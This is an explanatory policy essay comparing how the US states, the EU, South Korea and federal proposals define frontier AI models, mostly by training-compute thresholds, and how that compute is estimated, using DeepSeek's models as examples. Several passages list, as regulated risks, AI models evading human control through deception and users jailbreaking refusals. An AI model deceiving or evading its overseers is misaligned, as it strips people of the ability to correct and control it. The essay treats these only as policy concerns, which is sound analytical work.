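# Frontier-model definitions in AI regulation and the case for outcome-based rules by domain

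## What a frontier-model rule is and why it needs a definition

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have laws that place special duties on developers of such models, and most of these laws identify the models by the computing power used to train them. Lawmakers were debating this approach before any of the American statutes existed. On 29 September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have made companies test their largest models for safety and limit the risks they found. According to Fortune (2024), these were models that cost more than $100 million to train.

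Newsom (2024) objected to that criterion in his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, writing that the key question was whether to base the threshold on "the cost and number of computations" or on a system's actual risks. He feared that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones, in which case the bill would give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, yet applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

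These two objections call for different repairs. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, legislators should examine models more closely and judge them by what they can do instead of what they cost. If the danger depends on the setting, legislators should focus on hospitals, banks and employers, and mostly leave the models alone. Newsom did not choose between the two, but he agreed with Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a press release from Wiener's office, lists the catastrophes he had in mind: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, chemical, nuclear or biological weapons, and automated crime. A rule about high-risk settings would probably miss most of these, because it would cover a power company but not the person attacking it.

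### Where the category came from

The white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) did much to shape the idea that the most advanced models need their own rules. Some of its 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies with an obvious stake in the result. The paper used "frontier AI" to mean highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale. Its examples included helping a non-expert to make a biological weapon and evading human control by deception. The definition includes "could" because many of the proposed precautions come before anyone knows what a model can do. The paper left out narrow models, such as one built to search for toxic molecules, on the reasoning that whoever builds one intends or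 at least foresees the harm, so more targeted law can deal with it. This exclusion covers some of the models Newsom later worried about.

Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons for treating frontier models separately. One is that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, so a developer may not know everything a model can do when releasing it. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic and unscrambling words, have seemed to appear suddenly. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are, as Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged. The argument does not depend on them, though, because people also discover abilities after release. Users found that telling a model to reason step by step improved its answers, and a model with a calculator and a search engine can do things it cannot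 do alone.

Misuse is also hard to prevent once the public can use a model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get around the refusals. Better training may make jailbreaks rarer, but it helps less when the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on circumstances the developer never sees. For example, a company might want persuasive text for its staff, while a propagandist might want it for a disinformation campaign.

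The remaining reason is that capabilities spread. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, while running a finished one cost far less. Meta offered its LLaMa model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week users had posted the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) on public websites. In March, a Stanford team tried to recreate ChatGPT by adapting LLaMa with sample answers from an OpenAI model, which cost less than $600.

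For these reasons, Anderljung and colleagues concluded that sector-specific rules, though valuable, would probably leave some of the gravest risks unaddressed. A regulator who watches a small number of identifiable users in safety-critical sectors will not see a criminal who downloads the same model. In 2023, they acknowledged that deployed models did not yet appear to have the capabilities they feared. Models have since come closer to having them. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were restricting their latest models to selected organisations because the models were so effective at cyber offence and defence.

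The white paper concedes that its definition lacks the precision regulation needs. Some of its authors preferred a different one, based on whether a developer was pushing the limits of what AI can do. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on the problem in the summer of 2023, distinguished these two meanings of "frontier". It can mean the current cutting edge, in which case models leave the category as better ones arrive, or it can mean anything above some level of risk, in which case a model stays in the category however old it gets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the cutting-edge meaning and counts models and systems no more than a year behind the best. A fixed threshold of computing power fits neither meaning well, because models above it never drop out of the category and nobody has measured whether they are risky.

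### Triggers, duties and proxies

A frontier-model rule has a trigger, which determines the models or companies it covers, and duties, which are the things the developer must then do. In American banking law, for example, a bank with $250 billion or more in assets counts as systemically important and faces closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve, but the asset threshold does not specify what that scrutiny involves. The duties for AI developers could also vary under the same trigger. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) contrast a broad principle, that frontier systems should be safe and secure, with a specific rule that developers must test for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol.

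The definition determines which models trigger the rule's duties. The Institute for Law & AI pointed out in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* that nobody can obey or enforce a rule about frontier models without a way to tell which models it covers. If the boundary is unclear, a cautious company may spend money on duties it does not have, while another may break the law without knowing it.

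Most triggers rely on a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what legislators care about. With speed limits, legislators care about crashes, but a police officer can't measure how dangerous a car is at a given moment and can measure its speed. A limit of 65 miles per hour prohibits driving at 70 on an empty, dry road, which may endanger nobody, and allows driving at 60 in fog, which may kill someone. Legislators accept these errors because everyone knows in advance where the line is. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, uses the speed limit as an example of a legal "rule", where a definite result follows from a definite fact. Rules are usually contrasted with "standards", such as a requirement to drive with reasonable care, which handles the fog case better but leaves drivers to guess what a court will consider reasonable.

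*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a current AI model as its trained parameters (the weights) plus its architecture, the design of the network that uses them. A system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. GPT-3.5 was a model, and ChatGPT was a system built on it. The distinction matters when a regulator wants a problem fixed, because a change to the system can leave the model as it was. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5, then let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures. The disclosures changed the system, but the model may well have kept whatever personal data it had absorbed. Conversely, Sexton observes that products such as OpenAI Codex and Claude Code, which let models operate a computer, are systems with risks of their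 own, and that rules about models will not cover them.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Sexton likens measuring it to counting how often the beads of an abacus move. The American laws set their threshold at 10^26 FLOPs, a one followed by 26 zeros.

Training compute is a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. The Institute for Law & AI warns that definitions built from nested proxies are especially prone to drift from their purpose. Toner and Fist note that, for a given type of model, more training compute goes with more capability, but a better algorithm can achieve the same capability with less compute. A speed limit doesn't have this problem, because the physics of a collision doesn't change. Risk depends on who gets hold of a model and what they do with it, and *The California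 Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by the expert group Newsom convened after his veto, observes that training compute reflects neither. People may also change their behavior to stay below a threshold. For example, American financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, so some customers split large transactions into smaller ones.

Legislators use proxies for risk as triggers largely because of timing. A developer can estimate training compute while it is still drawing up the budget, but capability tests need a trained model, and evidence of impact is available only once people are using it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that a duty about how to handle training data is of little use to a company that learns it is covered only after release. Triggers closer to actual harm better reflect what legislators care about, but they can only be applied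 later.

A rough trigger is easier to defend when it imposes only a light duty. Mistakenly covering a harmless model places a small burden on its developer if the rule requires a report, but a large one if it requires a licence. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) accordingly treats a compute threshold as an initial filter for models of potential concern, and says it should not decide whether a risk is acceptable. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which argues for using compute, acknowledges that some high-compute models may be of minimal concern while some low-compute models could be a serious risk.

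### Vague, arbitrary or wrongly scoped

Critics of frontier-model definitions often conflate three complaints. A definition can be vague, so that nobody can tell what it covers. It can be arbitrary, meaning that it is clear but has no real connection to harm. Or it can be wrongly scoped, covering too much or too little. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) lists requirements for legal definitions and traces them to their legal origins. This list helps separate at least the complaints about vagueness and scope.

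A vague law doesn't give people fair warning of what it covers. The US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a law denies due process if people "of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning", and EU law has a similar principle of legal certainty. Most developers will know whether they are above or below a compute threshold, although it can be hard to decide which operations to count. They would find it harder to tell whether a model has "dangerous capabilities", because the term doesn't specify how dangerous the capabilities must be or which test to use.

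The most common criticism of compute thresholds is that they are arbitrary. Crossing the 10^26 FLOP line in SB 1047 would have obliged a developer to plan and test for safety, but would not in itself have outlawed the model. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz overlooked this when he asked of 10^26 FLOP, "what if that's the size of the model you need to, like, cure cancer?", as quoted by ABC News in *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* (2024). A better objection is that there is little justification for choosing 10^26 over another figure. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, found nothing in the research literature to suggest that models above that figure are particularly likely to be catastrophic. As late as August 2026, Maldonado wrote in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the definitions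 have no strong technical basis.

This is a weak objection to the exact number. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in comments titled *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, reply that a speed limit of 65 rather than 66 is also somewhat arbitrary, and governments set speed limits anyway. The drafters also had a reason for the figure. When they chose it, the most capable models had used about 5×10^25 FLOP or less, so 10^26 marked the next generation, about which nobody knew much. That was a respectable reason, but it weakens as models above the threshold become familiar. The more serious question is whether compute is the right thing to measure at all. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept proxies in general, which they say the law uses all the time, but they object to using compute as one.

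Scope is a separate issue, because a definition can be clear and sensibly chosen and still cover the wrong models. Schuett ties over-inclusion to proportionality, the principle that regulation should go no further than its aim requires, and under-inclusion to effectiveness. Most of Newsom's veto message is about scope. His example of over-inclusion is large systems doing trivial work, and his example of under-inclusion is small dangerous models.

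Distinguishing between these complaints helps because fixing one can make another worse. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since revoked, contained two definitions with different weaknesses. The main one covered models with high performance at tasks posing "a serious risk to security". It was based directly on harm, but developers had to guess how high the performance and how serious the risk had to be. The stopgap definition, used for reporting, set a precise threshold of 10^26 operations for general-purpose models but did not refer to harm.

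### What a rule can aim at

Training compute is a feature of models, and legislators who give up on it can instead target companies, uses or outcomes. A rule that targets models, as SB 1047 did, applies because of how developers built a model or what it can do. A rule that targets companies might cover those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, the figure in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text. The EU targets a use when it bans most AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in school. An outcome-based rule sets a result, such as a maximum injury rate, without prescribing how to achieve it.

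Newsom's phrase "actual risks" could refer to either uses or outcomes, which are easy to confuse. In *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* (Hyperdimensional, May 2024), Dean Ball questioned the emotion ban because he saw no obvious reason to forbid software from reading a colleague's face when a person may lawfully do it. He wanted law to govern conduct, so that fraud is illegal whatever tool is used, which is close to regulating outcomes but not the same. Rules about uses can have little connection to outcomes. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that Ball and Ramakrishnan examine, would have required businesses to write risk management plans and impact assessments when AI played a part in decisions such as hiring, but an employer could complete these documents even if its hiring was unfair.

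## The legal definitions now in use

Most American definitions of a frontier model take their threshold of 10^26 operations from the stopgap definition in President Biden's Executive Order 14110. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the order's main definition described "dual-use foundation models" largely by their abilities. Such a model was trained on broad data, worked across many contexts, had at least tens of billions of parameters, and performed very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that posed a serious threat to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts make or use weapons of mass destruction, automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model with these abilities met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, such as training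 it to refuse to explain how to make nerve gas.

The order required the Department of Commerce to write precise technical conditions for the reporting duties and keep them up to date. Until the department wrote them, the duties covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, with more than 10^23. The biological figure is a thousand times lower, presumably because a specialised model can be dangerous at a scale where a chatbot is not. The state laws that followed kept only the general figure.

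### From a capability test to a cost floor

The version of California's SB 1047 that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if it met either of two tests. The first was training compute above 10^26 operations. The second was enough training compute that the developer could reasonably expect the model to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations, judged by common benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The drafters added the second test because better algorithms would eventually produce the same ability with less compute.

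Companies and other critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and the State Assembly amended it repeatedly. The final version dropped the performance test and added a cost test. To be covered, a model now had to take more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned (further trained) a covered model created a new covered model if it used at least 3×10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

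The May drafters joined the tests with "or" to avoid covering too few models, so their version covered every model above 10^26 operations and some below it. The Assembly changed the word to "and" to avoid covering too many, which left only some of the models above 10^26. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the change had no immediate effect, because any training run of that size cost more than $100 million in 2024. The difference would have appeared later. Suppose that in 2028 one company matches a 2024 frontier model using 10^25 operations, and another trains a model with 2×10^26 operations for $60 million. The May version would have covered both models, and the final version neither.

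When Newsom vetoed the bill, he objected that it ignored small models that might be as dangerous as large ones, but an earlier version had a clause that would have covered at least some of them, which the bill's opponents got removed. The clause would still have missed some because it was based on general performance, and a small model built only for chemistry might do badly on general benchmarks.

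### One definition in three states

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It defines frontier models by training compute, without the performance test or the cost floor, and none of its definitions refers to what a model can do. It starts from foundation models, which it also requires to be designed for general output. A "frontier model" is a foundation model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or has begun to, so the duties can apply before the model exists. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

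Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, including details such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and it must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers have to publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of their risk assessments, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. A start-up that crosses the compute threshold must still meet the duties that apply to every frontier developer. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison by CSIS, a Washington research institute, describes SB 53 as covering only models from companies with at least $500 million in revenue, which is true only of the additional duties for large developers.

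The compute threshold also limits which disasters the law covers. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. If a model below the threshold, trained with 9×10^25 operations, did the same damage, the Act would encourage its developer to report it but not require it. The legislature acknowledges in the Act's opening findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation may then be necessary.

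New York took longer to adopt the same wording. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on the understanding that amendments would follow. According to CSIS, an earlier text combined the 10^26 figure with a $100 million cost floor, and separately covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one, which transfers much of the ability at a fraction of the cost. CSIS thinks legislators added the distillation clause because of DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model released in January 2025. It suggests they removed the clause because developers may find other ways to make small models powerful, which a clause naming one technique would not cover.

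The amendment that Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 replaced all this with California's definitions. It also changed the test for a large developer from compute to revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. It still differs from California's law in some ways. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when they have reason to believe one has occurred. It also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and share the cost of running the scheme. The section on civil penalties names only large frontier developers, so a small company that ignores its lighter duties faces no fine under that section.

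Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in early July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls its thresholds "materially identical" to those of the other two states. Its duties differ in that large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check their compliance. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes this as the first such mandate in the country. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the version that the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also delays the safety framework until 2028.

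The three states' agreement on a definition is weak evidence that it is a good one, because they did not reach it independently. California took its figure from the federal order, and New York and Illinois took their wording from California. The agreement is still useful to companies, which can work out once whether they have a frontier model and use the answer in all three states.

SB 3444, another bill before the Illinois General Assembly, does not use the shared wording. It covers models that exceed 10^26 operations or cost more than $100 million in compute. The final SB 1047 used the same figures but required a model to exceed both, so the cost test widens the category in SB 3444 rather than narrowing it. SB 3444 would also shield developers of covered models from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided that they published a safety protocol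 and met its other conditions. A company might therefore want its model to count as a frontier model.

### What counts as a "model"

The statutes define the compute threshold, 10^26 operations, more precisely than the model it applies to. California and New York both define an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, which would normally describe a whole AI system. Suppose a company sells a product that combines two models, each trained with 6×10^25 operations. Under the ordinary meaning of "model", neither is a frontier model. But if the whole product counts as one model, a lawyer could argue that it crosses the threshold. A court would probably reject this reading, since the threshold seems to be aimed at individual training runs, but the definition does not rule it out.

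This confusion is much older than the frontier laws. Sun and colleagues screened 896 academic papers and went through more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for definitions of "AI system" and "AI model". They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, but only 43 of "AI model". Many of those 43 defined a model only as part of a system, or defined a subtype such as "general-purpose AI model" without first explaining what a model was. Most of the official definitions were based on those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which had made the ambiguity worse with successive revisions.

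In a case that Sun and colleagues describe, a Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the company behind the underlying model because components they had added to the app had drawn out the obscene content. A frontier law that assigns duties to the developer of a "model" will raise the same question of who is responsible when a harmful ability comes partly from the model and partly from the software around it.

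### The European Union and South Korea

The American states define frontier models by training compute, while the European Union treats compute as evidence of a model's capabilities. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI model has "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", judged by suitable technical tools and benchmarks. Article 3(64) defines these capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the best models improve. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have them. Maldonado notes that its developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

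The European Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for this decision, including the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, benchmark results, and the numbers of registered business users and end users. Because the criteria include user numbers, a model can become a stronger candidate for designation without changing, as more people adopt it. The Institute for Law & AI considers the number of users too weak a sign of risk to serve as a definition on its own, but thinks it makes sense to consider it where harm grows with use.

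Crossing 10^25 therefore has a different effect in Europe from crossing 10^26 in California. California covers a developer above its threshold and not one below it, regardless of how capable the model is. In Europe, a developer above the threshold can contest its coverage if its model is mediocre, and the Commission can extend coverage to a highly capable model below it. The duties differ as well. In Europe, a provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The EU's code of practice detailing these duties covers large-scale manipulation as well as the weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control that concern the American states.

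South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves its compute threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 operations. This is closer to the American states' threshold than to the EU's.

### Federal proposals and orders

Congress has not enacted a definition. The closest to a bipartisan one is in a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June 2026, which DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes. The draft uses the states' 10^26 threshold, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that it adds a revenue threshold for all "frontier developers", while the states apply one only to large developers. For three years, the draft would also restrict state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, so companies below the federal revenue threshold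 could have neither federal nor state duties.

*The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a July 2026 commentary that mostly admires the draft, gives Safe Superintelligence as an example of a company that might benefit. Former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever's company has raised more than $3 billion. According to the commentary, it could have used that money to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and the draft would not require it to tell anyone.

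On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with four cosponsors from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a second commentary by the same writer, notes that the bill came only seven weeks after the draft.

A competing proposal would set the threshold ten times lower. In October 2026, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine frontier developers and their models. An evaluator who found a risk of mass casualties or of damage above $1 billion would have 72 hours to tell the department, which would have to convince a federal judge before it could stop a release.

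David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, criticised what appears to be the same draft on 17 October. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he objected that the bill treats models above 10^25 operations as frontier models and would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", though he allowed that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that rich laboratories could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than their smaller rivals, so a safety law would end up protecting the incumbents. The article puts today's leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, about 100 times the proposed threshold.

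Sacks is right that 10^25 operations no longer marks the frontier, if "frontier" means the most advanced models of the day. Whether the threshold is too low depends on what happens to a company that crosses it. A release could be blocked only after a finding of catastrophic danger, so a harmless model trained with 2×10^25 operations should not be blocked. Its developer might still have to pay for the evaluation that showed it was harmless, which is the cost that worries Sacks. A revenue floor like California's would spare start-ups most of that cost without raising the compute threshold.

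The White House has avoided setting a compulsory threshold. CSIS reports that it considered some form of government review before release after Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026, because the model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) gives the title of the order that followed on 1 June as "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". The order created only a voluntary arrangement through which companies can give the government early access to their models. Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* describes these as "certain advanced models", which does little to define them. Because the scheme is voluntary, no developer has to submit a model, however much compute it used or however capable it is, and the government's reach depends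 on which companies agree. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has testing agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

According to CSIS, the government issued an export-control directive on 12 June that blocked access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, for anyone who was not a US citizen. The directive named the models instead of defining a category. This avoids problems of definition, but officials can do it only once they know that a model exists and have decided that it is dangerous.

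Official vocabulary became even less precise on 29 September 2026, when another executive order told federal agencies to call all artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that this left the legal definition of AI unchanged. The order therefore created no new tier. In federal documents, the phrase now covers everything from spam filters to the most powerful models, although most researchers would reserve it for AI far more capable than people.

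### Three models under each regime

Three hypothetical models illustrate these differences. Wren has 30 billion parameters and used 3×10^24 operations and $6 million of compute. Its developer distilled it from a frontier model, and it matches the best models in general ability and in finding and exploiting software flaws. Heron used 2×10^25 operations and comes from a firm with $200 million in annual revenue. It is a good commercial model, but it is clearly behind the best and is not especially capable at anything dangerous. Albatross used 2×10^26 operations, is among the best models available, and comes from a start-up with many investors and $20 million in revenue.

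| Regime | Status | Wren (3×10^24, top-level capability) | Heron (2×10^25, mid-sized firm) | Albatross (2×10^26, little revenue) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, main definition | Revoked | Yes | Probably not | Yes, if it excels at dangerous tasks |
| Executive Order 14110, stopgap | Revoked | No | No | Yes |
| SB 1047, May 2024 | Superseded by later version | Yes, if its developer could have expected its performance | Only if comparable to a 10^26 model of 2024 | Yes |
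| SB 1047, final | Vetoed | No | No | Yes, if training cost over $100 million |
| California SB 53 | In force | No | No | Yes, lighter duties |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | No | No | Yes, lighter duties |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from January 2027, main duties from 2028 | No | No | Yes, lighter duties |
| EU AI Act | Enacted 2024 | Yes, on capability or by designation | Presumed yes, with a good case for rebuttal | Presumed yes |
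| South Korea's decree | In force | No | No | Meets the compute test |
| Great American AI Act draft | Discussion draft | No | No | No, if below the revenue floor |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026 | Probably as in the draft | Probably as in the draft | Probably as in the draft |
| Anthropic's draft, as Sacks describes it | Circulating in Congress | No | Yes | Yes |
| White House review | Voluntary | If submitted | If submitted | If submitted |

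Wren is the most troubling result because no American statute covers it, though it may be the most dangerous of the three, given its skill at cyberattacks and how easily people could copy and run a small model. This gap supports the complaint that compute thresholds cover too little. New York's earlier text would have counted Wren as a frontier model, since its developer made it by distillation for more than $5 million. Michigan's H.B. 4668, which is still at an early stage, would, according to CSIS, cover developers that spent more than $5 million of compute on a model and more than $100 million on all their models over the past year. That might cover Wren, but only if it came from a large laboratory.

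The EU definition does cover Wren, but it is somewhat vague. Below 10^25 there is no presumption, so the developer has to judge whether Wren's capabilities match those of "the most advanced models", without being told which models those are or which benchmarks to use. Whether it announces a match may therefore depend on how confident it is. The Commission can step in, but only after someone has noticed the model.

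Heron is the strongest example for calling the thresholds arbitrary. It counts as a frontier model under one American proposal and falls short by a factor of five under another, and nothing about Heron explains the difference. A presumption that developers can rebut may reasonably start at a lower threshold than a rule they cannot contest, and the EU is also concerned with a wider range of harms. These reasons explain part of the gap between the EU and the states, but not why the presumption should begin at 10^25 rather than 3×10^25.

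The regimes classify Albatross the same way but treat its developer differently. California exempts the developer from the safety framework requirement, the EU would not, and the federal draft could exempt it from every requirement. This is also a difference in scope, but it has little to do with compute. SB 53's findings mention not burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", but Albatross's developer is a smaller company at the frontier, so that reason does not apply to it. A better defence of the revenue test is that it shows which companies can afford an elaborate safety programme, but it does this poorly because a start-up can spend billions of investors' money before it sells anything. The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose sales take off in February keeps its lighter duties until the following January.

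### Drawing lines around fuzzy categories

Defenders of compute thresholds can point to other laws, besides speed limits, that set a workable cutoff for a category with no natural boundary. For example, an American energy statute regulates "small electric motors", but its definition did not settle every case. The Institute for Law & AI recounts that the Department of Energy decided in 2010 that the term covered motors between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small, and in 2011 a court upheld the department's range. Manufacturers could then tell from a motor's rating whether the rule applied.

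This answers the complaint about vagueness and most of the complaint about the exact figure, but it helps less with scope. Horsepower, like speed, means the same thing from year to year, while the ability developers can get from a given amount of compute keeps changing. If engineers built a 30-horsepower motor that the official test rated at 2, the department's range would have the same problem with it that California's threshold has with Wren.

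The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a frontier definition could work like the "new chemical substance" category in the US Toxic Substances Control Act, which imposes special controls on substances in that category. To avoid arguments about novelty, the Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies have made in the United States and treats anything not on it as new. Under a similar frontier definition, models would leave the category once regulators understood them well enough. The three state definitions don't provide for this.

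## How training compute is counted

The thresholds in these laws apply to training compute, which nobody can measure directly from a finished model. Someone has to estimate how many operations the training took and decide which ones count toward the total. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (not the 2024 paper with the same title), describes two standard ways to make the estimate.

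### Two methods

The parameter method starts from the model's design. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Passing one token through a model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. In training, the computer then works back through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. This gives a simple formula:

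training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The formula counts only active parameters, the ones used to process each token, because many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. The formula also ignores part of the work of attention, the step that relates each token to the rest of the text. This usually makes little difference. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8×10^25 operations and a more detailed count gives 4.06×10^25.

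The hardware method ignores the design and looks at the machines:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for how fast a chip can run without delays. In practice, chips lose time waiting for data and for each other, so they achieve only a share of that speed. This share, called utilisation, is typically 20% to 60% when training language models.

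The Joint Research Centre study compared the methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough to try both, and the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The study favors the hardware method for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about a company's design. However, chip-hours don't show which operations the chips were performing, so only the parameter method can easily separate the operations a law counts from those it doesn't.

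### DeepSeek's models as worked examples

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published enough about its V3 model for anyone to try both methods. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and its main training run used 14.8 trillion tokens. The parameter method gives:

6 × (37×10^9) × (14.8×10^12) ≈ 3.3×10^24 operations

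The same run took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800 processors, or about 9.6 billion chip-seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the run would have performed 9.5×10^24 operations if every chip had worked at peak speed throughout. The two methods therefore agree if the chips averaged about 35% of peak speed.

DeepSeek measured a slightly higher figure. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports 38.9%, or 43.7% if one includes the half of the attention calculation that a language model doesn't need. These give totals of 3.7×10^24 and 4.1×10^24 operations. The paper also reports that training takes 250 billion operations per token, which again gives a total of 3.7×10^24. The formula implies 222 billion per token, and attention presumably accounts for most of the difference.

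The hardware method gives the wrong total if the chip's peak speed and the utilisation rate are based on different number formats. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak speed is about twice its 16-bit peak. Multiplying the 8-bit peak by a utilisation rate measured against the 16-bit peak would give 7.4×10^24, double the right answer.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives an outside estimate of 2.9×10^24 operations. None of these differences affects V3's legal position, because its training used well under half of the EU's threshold of 10^25 and about a thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws.

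V3's successor comes much closer to the EU threshold. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V4-Pro, an open-weight model (anyone can download its weights) with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 9.7×10^24 operations, 3% below the threshold. That figure covers only pre-training, the long first run on general material. DeepSeek's later work on V3 added about 5% to its chip-hours, and a similar addition would take V4-Pro over the threshold. Counting attention would too, if it added as much as it seems to have added for V3. A full count would therefore probably put V4-Pro above 10^25, depending on what it includes.

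### What belongs in the total

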